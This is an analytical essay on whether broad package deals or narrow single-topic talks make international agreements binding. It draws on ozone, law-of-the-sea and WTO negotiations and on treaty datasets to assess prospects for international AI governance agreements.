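AI most resembles the ozone case in its small number of producers. Most of the computing power is in the United States and China, and the most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers. Governments could deny these chips to countries that stay out of an agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside it. This would put pressure on most countries, but less on China, which is building its own chip industry to escape such controls, and none on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

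Substitutes are harder to judge. Supporters of MIRI's agreement can argue that existing AI already offers most of the benefits people want, and the draft would preserve access to it. But a weaker AI model cannot replace a stronger one the way a new coolant replaced the old one in refrigerators, because companies are selling greater ability and governments want it for their economies and armies.

Ozone and AI differ most in what a country gains by acting alone. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chemicals that all countries release, so every tonne the United States cut helped a little. If the main danger from AI comes from the first superintelligence, whoever builds it, an American halt would achieve much less as long as another country continued. Experts also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so there is no accepted estimate of the benefits of a halt to compare with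 its costs.

Verification would have to work differently as well. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 in air samples without needing anyone's permission. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it is training a new model or running an old one, so inspectors would need access to chips, records or buildings. Limits on computation would also weaken over time, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation.

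Montreal's adjustments offer a way to handle that last problem. MIRI's researchers describe many of the numbers in their draft as guesses that need more study, and suggest leaving such details out of the main agreement. They cite the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which each country settles the details of inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty that let members vote to lower a computing limit, as Montreal's members can vote to lower the limit on a chemical, could keep up with the technology better than one that needed new ratifications for each change. States would have to accept that others might vote for a limit they opposed.

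Even this single aim needs rules on chips, training and research. The MIRI draft puts these rules in one text, but MIRI's researchers expect that governments would probably divide them among several agreements.

Domestic law might come before an international agreement, as it did when the United States banned CFC spray cans nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Maura Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence and a new government department to police the industry in September 2026. If Congress passed the bill, the United States would have a reason to want the same limits on its competitors.

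## The law of the sea and world trade: binding package deals on many topics

The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals and added others over thirty years. Governments instead negotiated package deals for the sea and for trade that covered many topics from the start. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, covers nearly every use of the ocean. The agreements that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 cover goods, farming, services and patents. Most of the world's states have accepted these deals.

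The law of the sea convention and the world trade agreements are the best examples of a wide agenda helping to produce binding law. But the United States has never joined the sea convention, and WTO members failed to agree on another package in the Doha Round, which began in 2001. The WTO has since made most of its progress on single topics, such as fisheries subsidies.

| | Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | WTO agreements, 1994 | Fisheries subsidies agreement, 2022 |
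|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | Navigation, fishing, oil, mining, pollution, research | Goods, farming, textiles, services, patents, disputes | Subsidies for three kinds of fishing |
| Exempt | Warships, from pollution rules; military disputes, if a state so chooses | National security measures; longer deadlines for poorer states | Two years' grace for poorer states in their own waters |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds vote after consensus failed | Consensus, under heavy pressure | Consensus |
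| Leading powers | China joined; the US did not | The US was a founder; China joined in 2001 | Both joined |
| Legal force and depth | In force since 1994; deep on zones and passage | In force since 1995; deepest for poorer states | In force since 2025; moderate |

### Three gains in one treaty

Governments had already tried smaller agendas for the sea. In 1958 they divided the subject among four treaties, which most newly independent states did not join (Treves, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*). In 1960 they held a second conference on just two questions, the width of the territorial sea and the limits of fishing rights. A compromise fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

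In early 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed another fairly narrow conference, on straits, overflight, fisheries and the width of the territorial sea. That November Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, called for an international regime for the deep seabed, where companies hoped to collect metal-rich nodules. The General Assembly merged these subjects and others into a single negotiation, the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982.

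The wide conference therefore succeeded where narrower ones had failed, but the comparison is imperfect. Treves points out that the number of independent states had doubled in the decade before Pardo's speech, and many of the new states cared more about fish and minerals than about navigation.

The package offered something to each of the main groups:

- Coastal states gained exclusive economic zones, in which they control the fish, oil and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore.
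- Naval powers gained "transit passage", a right to sail and fly through international straits without the coastal state's permission.
- Poorer states gained a share in deep seabed mining. An International Seabed Authority would license companies and also mine through an enterprise of its own.

The naval powers had a strong reason to bargain. Most states wanted territorial seas of 12 miles, which would have put more than 100 straits under national control, according to a history by the United Nations (1998). The Strait of Gibraltar, for example, is only eight miles wide. Under the ordinary rules for territorial seas, submarines had to surface and show their flag, and foreign aircraft had no right to fly over. The coastal states did not want foreign warships passing close to their shores. The final text gave the naval powers passage through the straits and left coastal states in control of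 them for most other purposes.

The negotiators also made smaller trades within the larger one. About thirty states had continental shelves that extended beyond 200 miles and wanted the minerals there. The treaty lets them claim those minerals, but they must pay a share of the revenue from beyond 200 miles into a fund for the treaty's members.

The gains were very uneven. The economic zones contain about 87% of the known offshore oil and gas, and the United Nations lists the United States, France and Australia among the main beneficiaries. Poorer states without long coastlines had put much of their hope in seabed mining, which has still not begun commercially in international waters.

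### The rules that held the sea package together

More than 160 states took part, and each could expect to dislike something in the text. The conference adopted a "gentleman's agreement" to seek consensus on every matter of substance. It could vote only after formally finding that all efforts at consensus had failed. That finding required two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the states taking part in that session (United Nations, 2014). These rules made it harder for a majority to outvote the naval powers, without letting a few states block the treaty indefinitely.

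The drafting method also made obstruction harder. In 1975 the chairs of the three main committees each wrote a single negotiating text, choosing freely among the proposals or using their own words. Later the conference's officers agreed to change the text only if a proposal had widespread and substantial support, so a delegation that disliked an article had to win over other delegations. By contrast, in the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, an objecting state could get a phrase removed just by withholding consent.

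Delegates could not easily reopen one part of the convention without endangering the rest. According to a conference statement from April 1982, amendments to one part "could have drastic implications for the whole" (United Nations, 1982). The convention also bans reservations except where it expressly permits them. Without the ban, a naval power could have accepted the rules on passage and refused those on mining, and a coastal state could have accepted the rules on its economic zone and refused those on passage through straits.

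A member can still exclude disputes over military activities and sea boundaries from the convention's compulsory courts and tribunals. These exceptions limit who can enforce the rules on the most sensitive subjects, but they don't remove the member's obligation to follow them.

### The US refusal and a twelve-year wait

By 1981 delegates had agreed on most of the text, but the new US president, Ronald Reagan, wanted to change the part on mining. The conference decided that it had exhausted its efforts to reach consensus. On 30 April 1982 it adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against.

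In a July statement, Reagan announced that the United States would not sign (Reagan Library, 1982). He approved of the rules on navigation and most other provisions. His objections to the mining part included the compulsory transfer of private technology, a decision process that gave the United States too small a role, and amendments that could bind it without its approval. He noted that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's gross national product. That December, the British government told parliament that it could not ratify unless the mining terms became satisfactory (Hansard, 1982).

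Mining may not have been Reagan's only objection, so better mining terms might not have been enough for him. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* quotes a June 1982 diary entry in which he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions", though the think tank itself opposes the treaty.

The United States could have blocked the convention under a strict consensus rule, but the conference was able to adopt it by vote. The convention then needed sixty ratifications to take effect. Guyana provided the sixtieth in November 1993, and the convention entered into force a year later. Almost all of the first sixty countries to ratify were developing countries, which would have had to run and pay for the Seabed Authority without most of the industrialised world.

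To avoid this, the UN Secretary-General had begun informal talks in 1990. Delegates identified nine problems with the mining part and met fifteen times, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*. The resulting agreement of July 1994 overrides the original mining rules where they conflict. It removed compulsory technology transfer and production limits, and reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the United States if it joined. Germany, Japan, France, China, Russia and Britain all became parties within a few years. The convention had 172 parties in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026).

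Staying out of the convention thus got the industrialised states what they had failed to get by negotiating. Poorer states gave up much of what they had gained in the bargain, while the economic zones and passage rights stayed the same. The concession mattered less than it would have in 1982, because delegates had written the mining rules for an industry they expected to start soon, and by 1990 they no longer expected that.

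The United States still has not joined, although presidents have sought the Senate's consent since 1994. It treats parts of the convention as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026). In 1983 it claimed a 200-mile economic zone, and no country has challenged the claim. It is now considering whether to allow seabed mining without the Authority's permission. In November 2026 a Canadian company expected a US agency to decide by mid-December whether to let it mine in international waters, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The package deal could not prevent a powerful state from getting the convention's main benefits without accepting its obligations.

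### What states gave and got in the Uruguay Round

Trade negotiators had a better way to exclude outsiders. The central rule of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), known as "most-favoured-nation", required a member that lowered a tariff for one country to lower it for all members. Most developing countries therefore gained from other countries' tariff cuts while keeping their own markets fairly closed. In the 1970s, rich countries negotiated extra agreements on subjects such as subsidies, but most developing countries declined to sign them.

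The Uruguay Round (1986–1994) ended this arrangement with a "single undertaking", which required any state joining the new WTO to accept almost all the agreements together.

| Topic | Who wanted change | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Countries that export food | Replace import quotas with tariffs, then cut the tariffs |
| Textiles | Developing countries that export clothing | End rich countries' special quotas over ten years |
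| Services | The US and Europe | Common rules, with each state listing the markets it would open |
| Patents and copyright | The US, Europe and Japan | Minimum standards, including 20-year patents |

Countries could not easily have reached an agreement on any of these topics alone. *The Millennium Round and Developing Countries* describes the patent agreement as harmful to developing countries by itself, but necessary to get concessions elsewhere, most notably on textiles. Under the textile agreement, countries that exported clothing also had to lower some of their own trade barriers, according to a US presidential document in the American Presidency Project.

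Linking issues also put the whole round at risk. Agriculture was the most contentious issue, according to *The Uruguay Round and Developing Countries*, and the talks broke down in December 1990 because Europe and the United States failed to agree on it. Rich countries eventually agreed to cut their farm tariffs by 36% over six years, with smaller cuts over ten years for poorer countries.

Economists disagree about whether the bargain was fair. A World Bank paper, *The Unbalanced Uruguay Round Outcome*, argues that rich countries' lower import barriers benefited both sides, but that the new rules on services and intellectual property could prove costly to the countries that adopted them. Cutting a tariff usually helps a country's own consumers, whereas a poor country that starts enforcing foreign patents must pay for the enforcement and may also pay more for medicines.

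### How leaving GATT put pressure on the others

Poorer countries accepted this partly because refusing had become dangerous. In 1991 the United States and the European Community agreed on what they privately called "the power play", according to Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, a law professor who had worked for the US trade representative. It had three steps:

1. They would withdraw from the 1947 agreement, which would end their duty to give its members their best tariffs.
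2. They would sign a new agreement with the same substance, called GATT 1994.
3. They would offer its benefits only to countries that accepted all the main WTO agreements, including the one on patents.

A country that refused would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. In the earlier example of two states bargaining over linked topics, each state compared a deal with no agreement, which had a fixed value of zero. The power play lowered that value. Suppose the new agreements would leave a country 2 worse off than the old rules did, and exclusion from both markets would leave it 5 worse off. The country would sign to avoid the larger loss.

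*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) extends this argument to trade rounds in general. Members formally decided by consensus, but they concluded each round through bargaining based on power, and the results were lopsided and might leave some states worse off. The single undertaking therefore combined a real exchange with coercion. The end of the textile quotas is evidence of the exchange, but it cannot show how many countries would have accepted the patent rules without the threat.

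### Why the same method failed in the Doha Round

WTO members began the Doha Round in November 2001, again as a single undertaking. It covered farm subsidies, industrial tariffs, services and many other topics. The talks collapsed in July 2008 when the United States and India could not agree on how far developing countries could raise farm tariffs during an import surge. By 2015 members no longer agreed on whether to continue the round.

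Steinberg attributes the stalemate to changes in bargaining power. Developing countries now had to open their own markets, so they demanded more in return, especially on agriculture, where farm lobbies in Europe and the United States resisted. Rich countries wanted regulatory reforms that many poorer governments lacked the capacity to carry out.

Developing countries had also learned to use linkage defensively. When they held a common position on a single issue, a rich country could offer one of them a private concession to abandon it. In the Doha Round they took common positions on several issues at once, so each country had something to lose by defecting. The wide agenda made it easier for them to block a deal, although a wide agenda had earlier helped create the WTO.

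The power play was no longer available either. By 2009 the European Community had separate trade agreements covering about forty countries, and the United States had agreements with fifteen. These agreements guaranteed market access independently of the WTO, so a threat to leave it would not have put those countries' access to the European and American markets at risk. The existing WTO rules would also stay in force if the round failed, and many members preferred them to the new terms on offer.

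In 2004, WTO members dropped three contested topics from the Doha Round (investment, competition policy and government procurement) but still could not agree on the rest. The number of topics mattered less than what members could expect to happen if they refused a deal.

### Single topics at the WTO

In 2013, WTO members completed one topic separately from the rest of the round. The resulting Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, simplifies customs procedures. It lets a developing country divide its duties into those it will carry out at once, those it needs more time for, and those it will carry out only after receiving help to build capacity. India still linked the agreement to another topic, delaying it for months in 2014 to obtain assurances about its food stockpiles.

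Members took much longer to agree on fisheries subsidies, which were on the Doha agenda in 2001 but had no agreement until June 2022. The agreement prohibits subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks (unless the subsidy helps to rebuild them), and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. It entered into force on 15 September 2025, after two-thirds of the WTO's members had accepted it. It binds only the members that have accepted it, including the United States, the EU and China.

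Members reached this agreement by leaving out the broader subsidies that help build oversized fishing fleets. India has led the opposition to proposed rules on those subsidies. The agreement will lapse in September 2029, four years after it entered into force, unless members adopt comprehensive rules by then or decide to keep it. Goldstein and Sykes (2025), in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, give subsidies for overfishing as an example of a simple issue on which members lacked consensus. This fits the broader subsidies but overstates the case for the topic as a whole, since members had banned some overfishing subsidies three years earlier.

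The consensus rule still applied when the topic was narrow. In 2024 more than 120 members asked to add an agreement on investment facilitation to the WTO. The agreement would have bound only the members that joined it, but India and South Africa blocked the request.

The original package has also become harder to sustain. Goldstein and Sykes argue that the WTO's detailed rules and binding dispute system made it too rigid, while the need for consensus prevented members from updating the rules as China's economy grew. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019, and has raised tariffs above the limits it had accepted. Goldstein and Sykes call this an informal exit. Howse (2026) disputes that the WTO may need extreme measures to survive and thinks it is resilient enough to evolve. On either view, a package can remain binding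 law while its most powerful member disregards much of it.

### Different priorities, and chips, models or training as the gain

The sea and trade packages worked because states valued topics differently, could not pick only the parts they liked, and had something to lose by staying out. Today's AI forums meet the first condition only partly. Governments at the UN gave capacity-building high priority, and some European governments want rules on advanced AI. But a package deal also requires the countries that lead in AI to want something that others can supply, as the naval powers in the law of the sea talks needed passage through other countries' straits. The United States might want help against chip smuggling, sites for data centres, or markets for American models, but the AI forums have concentrated on safety, rights and development.

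Access to advanced chips is the most promising benefit to offer, because a government can grant or refuse export licences. Buyers also need new chips every few years, so a supplier could keep its leverage after an agreement took effect. But the United States already negotiates over chips with individual countries and small groups. A country that has secured chips this way has less reason to accept a wider package, much as separate trade agreements weakened the pressure on countries in the Doha Round.

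Access to models is a weaker incentive. A company can cut off a customer who uses a model on its servers, but neither the company nor its government can take back a model that people have downloaded. Where good open models exist, access to a closed one is valuable only to the extent that the closed model is better.

Capacity-building cannot be withdrawn either once people have the skills, but countries can tie it to obligations, as they did in the Trade Facilitation Agreement. A country might agree to test AI systems or report incidents once it had received the money and training to do so. This could produce useful binding duties in many countries, though not in the few that host the leading AI developers.

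### All or nothing, and the price of staying out

AI forums generally let states choose which parts to accept, as the Council of Europe's treaty does on private companies. Governments can also endorse the New Delhi Declaration without joining any of its initiatives. Banning such choices would make bargains more reliable but could drive states away. Under such a ban, the United States might not have signed the Council of Europe's treaty.

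States also lose very little by staying out of these forums. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement and lost no access to any market or technology. Selling advanced chips only to members would put real pressure on states to join, but the scheme would need the support of the United States, which would feel almost none of that pressure.

An AI package on the Uruguay model would therefore probably follow American priorities. Importing countries might accept strict security rules for data centres in exchange for chips, while American developers accepted few limits. China could weaken the arrangement by selling its own chips and models to countries that refused to join. In 1991 the two largest markets acted together, which left hesitant countries with no comparable alternative. The equivalent for AI would be a joint offer by the United States and China.

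Even with such an offer, timing would be a serious problem. The sea convention took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force, and the Uruguay Round took more than seven years. By the time an AI package of this size was ready, rules based on the cost of computing or the abilities of current models could be as outdated as the 1982 rules on mining. Letting members adjust the limits by vote, as under the Montreal Protocol, would reduce this risk.

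## What studies of many treaties and organisations show

The agreements on ozone, the sea and trade are famous partly because they succeeded, so they may give a misleading picture of how scope relates to legal force. Political scientists have also studied much larger samples of treaties, negotiations and organisations. These studies help answer narrower questions, such as whether linking topics helps negotiators agree and whether binding treaties achieve their aims, but none estimates whether adding topics makes a binding outcome more or less likely.

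### Thin evidence for the scope conjectures

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal published their conjectures about institutional design alongside eight case studies by other scholars. In the closing article, *Rational Design* (2001), they counted nearly 70% of the findings as strongly positive and about 11% as strongly negative.

These percentages cover 16 conjectures, only three of which concern scope. No case study tested whether scope grows with the number of actors. Two tested whether it grows with distributional conflict. One of them supported the conjecture, and the other, on aviation, found evidence somewhat against it. Only one study tested whether scope grows when states are tempted to cheat, and it supported that conjecture.

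Both positive results came from Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach's study of environmental problems where some states pollute and others suffer. A state upstream on a polluted river has little reason to join an agreement that would mainly punish it, so downstream states have to offer it something, such as money. Koremenos and colleagues treat this reward as a widening of scope. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, objected that Mitchell and Keilbach had redefined scope as a choice among three types of bargain instead of measuring how many issues each bargain covered. If Duffield is right, the project produced almost no evidence about the number of issues.

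Duffield also pointed out that nine of the 16 conjectures appeared in two or fewer case studies. Five of the eight studies dealt with economics, and none with human rights or science and technology. The framework gave little attention to the power of leading states or to existing institutions that could host a new agreement, both of which have mattered a great deal in talks on AI. Koremenos and Snidal replied in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003), defending their simple framework as a first step that later research could build on.

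### A random sample of UN-registered treaties

Koremenos later built a much larger dataset, which Koremenos (2009) describes in *The Continent of International Law*. It is a random sample of the agreements that states have registered with the UN, of which there were then more than 50,000. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security, and the version in Koremenos's 2016 book contains 234 agreements.

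Coders answered more than 500 questions about the design of each agreement. Different people judged the problem it was meant to solve, including whether states would be tempted to cheat. If the same people had done both, a coder who had just read a treaty's strict inspection rules might have assumed that its members feared cheating.

The book's first chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016), reports large differences between subjects:

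- More than 80% of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones.
- States had attached reservations to 32% of human rights agreements by the time they took effect, but to only 1% of economic agreements.
- International organisations help to monitor 63% of disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements.

These results suggest that an AI treaty's subject would strongly affect its design. A treaty on trade in AI chips and a treaty on AI and privacy could each cover one topic and still have very different rules on monitoring and withdrawal. But the results compare kinds of topic, not short and long agendas. They also cannot show what makes an outcome binding, because every agreement in the sample is binding, since the UN registers only agreements that create obligations under international law.

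### What a sample of signed treaties leaves out

A sample of treaties excludes negotiations that failed and texts that governments never meant to be binding. It would include the 2008 ban on cluster munitions but not the failed attempt at a weaker protocol in 2011 or any declaration from the AI summits.

This selection problem can hide an effect of any size or direction. Suppose a researcher finds 50 treaties on a subject, 40 with narrow agendas and 10 with wide ones. The conditions in each row of the table would produce that same sample.

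| Narrow talks started | Share ending in a treaty | Wide talks started | Share ending in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 10% | 20 | 50% |

In the first row, narrow talks are four times as likely to succeed as wide ones. In the second, scope makes no difference, and in the third, wide talks are five times as likely to succeed as narrow ones. The researcher could not tell which row was true without counting the talks that failed.

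Studying only formal organisations causes a similar problem. Koremenos criticises earlier research for concentrating on "entities with hallways and bathrooms", because states often cooperate without creating a formal organisation.

### Linkage in alliance and trade talks

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) examines negotiations over military alliances in Europe between 1860 and 1945. Paul Poast added new data on failed talks to a database of concluded alliances, then compared similar negotiations with and without an offer of trade concessions. The offers made agreement more likely.

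This is the most direct evidence that adding a topic can help produce a treaty, but the alliance talks differ considerably from AI forums. They usually involved only a few governments, all seeking a binding treaty from the start, and the added topic was a benefit one side could offer the other. Governments may also have offered trade concessions mainly when they already expected the talks to succeed. Comparing similar negotiations reduces this problem but cannot account for unrecorded differences.

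Christina Davis's *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) examines American negotiations with Japan and Europe over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. Japan and Europe opened their farm markets further when the negotiating procedure tied agriculture to industrial goods. Exporters of cars or machinery then had a reason to press their own governments for concessions on food. Davis measured how far governments liberalised, which is closer to an agreement's depth than to its legal force.

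The two studies support the argument that wide agendas help when each topic offers something to a government that would otherwise refuse, but they don't show that adding topics helps by itself. Davis's result also fits the history of the sea convention and the Uruguay Round, where the rules made it hard for states to accept only the parts they liked.

### Broad organisations tend to be small

A wide agenda may also be easier to manage among similar countries. In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) followed 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. They measured scope each year by counting how many of 25 policy areas an organisation was responsible for. They also used the wording of each organisation's founding documents to class it as general-purpose, with an open-ended aim such as "an ever closer union", or task-specific, with a defined problem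 to solve.

The median general-purpose organisation had ten members, and the median task-specific one had 110. General-purpose organisations took on an average of 6.2 additional policy areas after their founding, while task-specific ones typically added one. Hooghe and colleagues explain this by the trust that an open-ended commitment requires. A government that joins an organisation to deliver mail across borders knows roughly what it is agreeing to, but one that joins a political union does not, so it cares more about whether the other members share its values.

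Their data support this explanation. The larger an organisation's membership, the less its members had in common in religion, culture, location, political system and legal tradition. General-purpose organisations were also more careful about whom they admitted. Of the 32 general-purpose organisations, 28 required unanimity to accept a new member, while 31 of 44 task-specific organisations needed only a majority.

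The Council of Europe fits the general pattern, although it is one of the four general-purpose organisations that do not require unanimity to admit new members. Its AI convention covers many topics and came from a body of 46 states with shared commitments on human rights. The UN Global Dialogue combines an equally wide agenda with 193 very different states, which is unusual in this sample. This may help to explain why governments gave the Dialogue so little power, but Hooghe and colleagues' figures on membership and scope cannot test that because they do not show whether an organisation's decisions are binding. The sample also leaves out informal summits, so it cannot show why some groups of states never create an organisation.

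### Deeper obligations and fewer members

Researchers have studied a related trade-off between how much a treaty requires (its depth) and how many states join it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that a treaty open to everyone from the start tends to be shallow, because it has to suit its most reluctant members. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that this argument assumes all members take on the same obligations. If a treaty can set stricter obligations for some states than for others, a reluctant state can join without lowering the standard for the rest. "Broader" in Gilligan's title refers to membership, not topics.

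Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* analyses when it is worth offering different terms to different states. In the model, a founding state pays others to join. A single treaty gives every member the same payment, which must be large enough to persuade the most reluctant one, so the others receive more than they needed. Separate deals avoid this overpayment but require more negotiations.

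For example, suppose that three states would join for payments of 1, 2 and 9, and that each negotiation costs 5.

| Approach | Payments | Negotiating costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty with equal payments | 27 | 5 | 32 |
| Three separate deals | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| One treaty, plus an extra deal with the third state | 13 | 10 | 23 |

The third approach is the cheapest, with the treaty paying each state 2 and a side agreement giving the most reluctant state another 7. Thompson and Verdier conclude that the part of an agreement that applies equally to everyone is likely to be shallow, with side agreements adding depth. The Montreal Protocol set easier terms for developing countries, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention lets each state choose its own terms for private companies.

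Thomas Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013). Fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect, and more countries joined treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes. A treaty on AI might therefore include inspections without deterring many countries from joining, especially if it also offered help with skills and computing power.

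That inference is uncertain because inspecting a data centre is more intrusive than reporting on a wetland, and because these results count all countries equally, including the few that host the leading AI developers. The sample also includes only treaties, so it has the same selection problem as Koremenos's.

### Whether binding treaties achieve their aims

Whether governments should want binding outcomes is a separate question from what makes outcomes binding. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design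 choice they found that might make treaties in those other fields more effective.

These findings are discouraging for the AI treaties governments have agreed so far. The Council of Europe's convention is mainly about human rights, and its Conference of the Parties cannot penalise a state that ignores it.

There are important exceptions to this average, however, including the Montreal Protocol. A treaty's effects are also hard to measure, because the states that join often differ from those that stay out, and the treaty can influence both. Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties by policy field and by mechanisms such as enforcement, not by how many topics they covered. Their review therefore gives good reason not to treat legal force as success, but it doesn't show whether a short or a long agenda is preferable.

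### Comparisons of AI instruments

Recent studies of AI governance classify many more texts than the case studies do. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing scope with legal force. They identified concepts such as privacy, innovation and human oversight in a set of international and EU documents. The table adds each text's legal status to their counts.

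| Text | Legal status | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force | 30 |
| OECD recommendation | Non-binding | 39 |
| G20 ministerial statement | Non-binding | 45 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Non-binding | 49 |
| EU expert group's ethics guidelines | Non-binding | 51 |
| EU AI Act | Binding EU law | 59 |

The two legal texts have the fewest and the most concepts, and all the non-binding ones fall in between. Six documents cannot establish a pattern, and the counts are only a rough measure of scope. The AI Act has 113 articles and the convention has 36, so the Act had room to cover more concepts. The convention's count is less certain than the others because the paper's description of its method lists a UN report in place of the convention.

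Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI instruments and institutions. They measured "breadth" by membership, not by number of topics. They also scored each case from 0 to 5 on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. This score is a poor substitute for a measure of legal force, because the non-binding OECD principles and the Council of Europe's treaty both scored 4. WAICO scored only 1 because the paper predates its founding agreement.

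Existing institutions may matter more than scope. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, classed 11 of 17 AI initiatives as coming from existing frameworks and six as coming from new ones. Only two had produced legal rules on AI, the Council of Europe's convention and the EU AI Act, and both came from existing frameworks. This fits Duffield's complaint that the Rational Design project neglected existing institutions, but it is weak evidence, because two initiatives picked at random from the 17 would both come from existing frameworks about 40% of the time. WAICO, a new organisation founded by treaty, is a later counterexample.

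Larger datasets exist, but their makers designed them for other purposes. According to Guey and colleagues, Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg have coded more than a hundred international AI institutions to map how they relate to each other. MIT's *AI Governance Map* uses language models to classify more than 1,000 documents by the risks and sectors they cover. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) draws on a database of 734 initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations. The last two would help measure topics, but they include national policies, which governments can adopt without other states' consent.

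None of these AI studies estimates how scope affects whether an outcome is binding. There are so few international treaties on AI that a statistical estimate would be very unreliable.

### A dataset that could test the effect

A useful dataset would take each attempt to reach an agreement as its unit, whether or not the attempt produced a text. For every attempt, researchers would need to record:

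- the topics in the original mandate and in the final text, using one fixed list of topics for all cases;
- whether the organisers had already chosen a treaty or a voluntary text when they set the agenda;
- the decision rule, the position of the leading powers, and whether an existing organisation hosted the talks;
- the result: no text, a voluntary text, a treaty that has not taken effect, or a treaty in force;
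- who and what the text exempts, and how much it requires states to change.

As in Koremenos's project, different people should code the agenda and the result, and those coding the result should also date it. The codebook for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) handles this well by recording an instrument's legal type separately from whether it is a draft, adopted or in force. A researcher who combined the two might count the Council of Europe's convention as binding today.

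A study comparing how often narrow and wide negotiations produce treaties would need a sample that extends well beyond AI. If 30% of narrow negotiations and 10% of wide ones ended in treaties, researchers would need about 60 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Those 120 negotiations would include roughly 24 treaties, far more than governments have made on AI. Controlling for the decision rule and the position of the leading powers would require even more cases. Some could come from negotiations on nuclear technology, biotechnology, the internet and chemicals.

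An easier first study would compare binding and non-binding texts from a single organisation. The International Labour Organization has adopted 193 conventions and more than 200 non-binding recommendations, all by the same two-thirds rule. Researchers could count the topics in each proposal when it first reached the agenda, then check whether delegates made it a convention or only a recommendation. They would have to exclude recommendations that accompany a convention. Because the organisation and its voting rule are the same for every text, neither could explain a difference in outcomes, though the findings would apply most clearly to labour standards.
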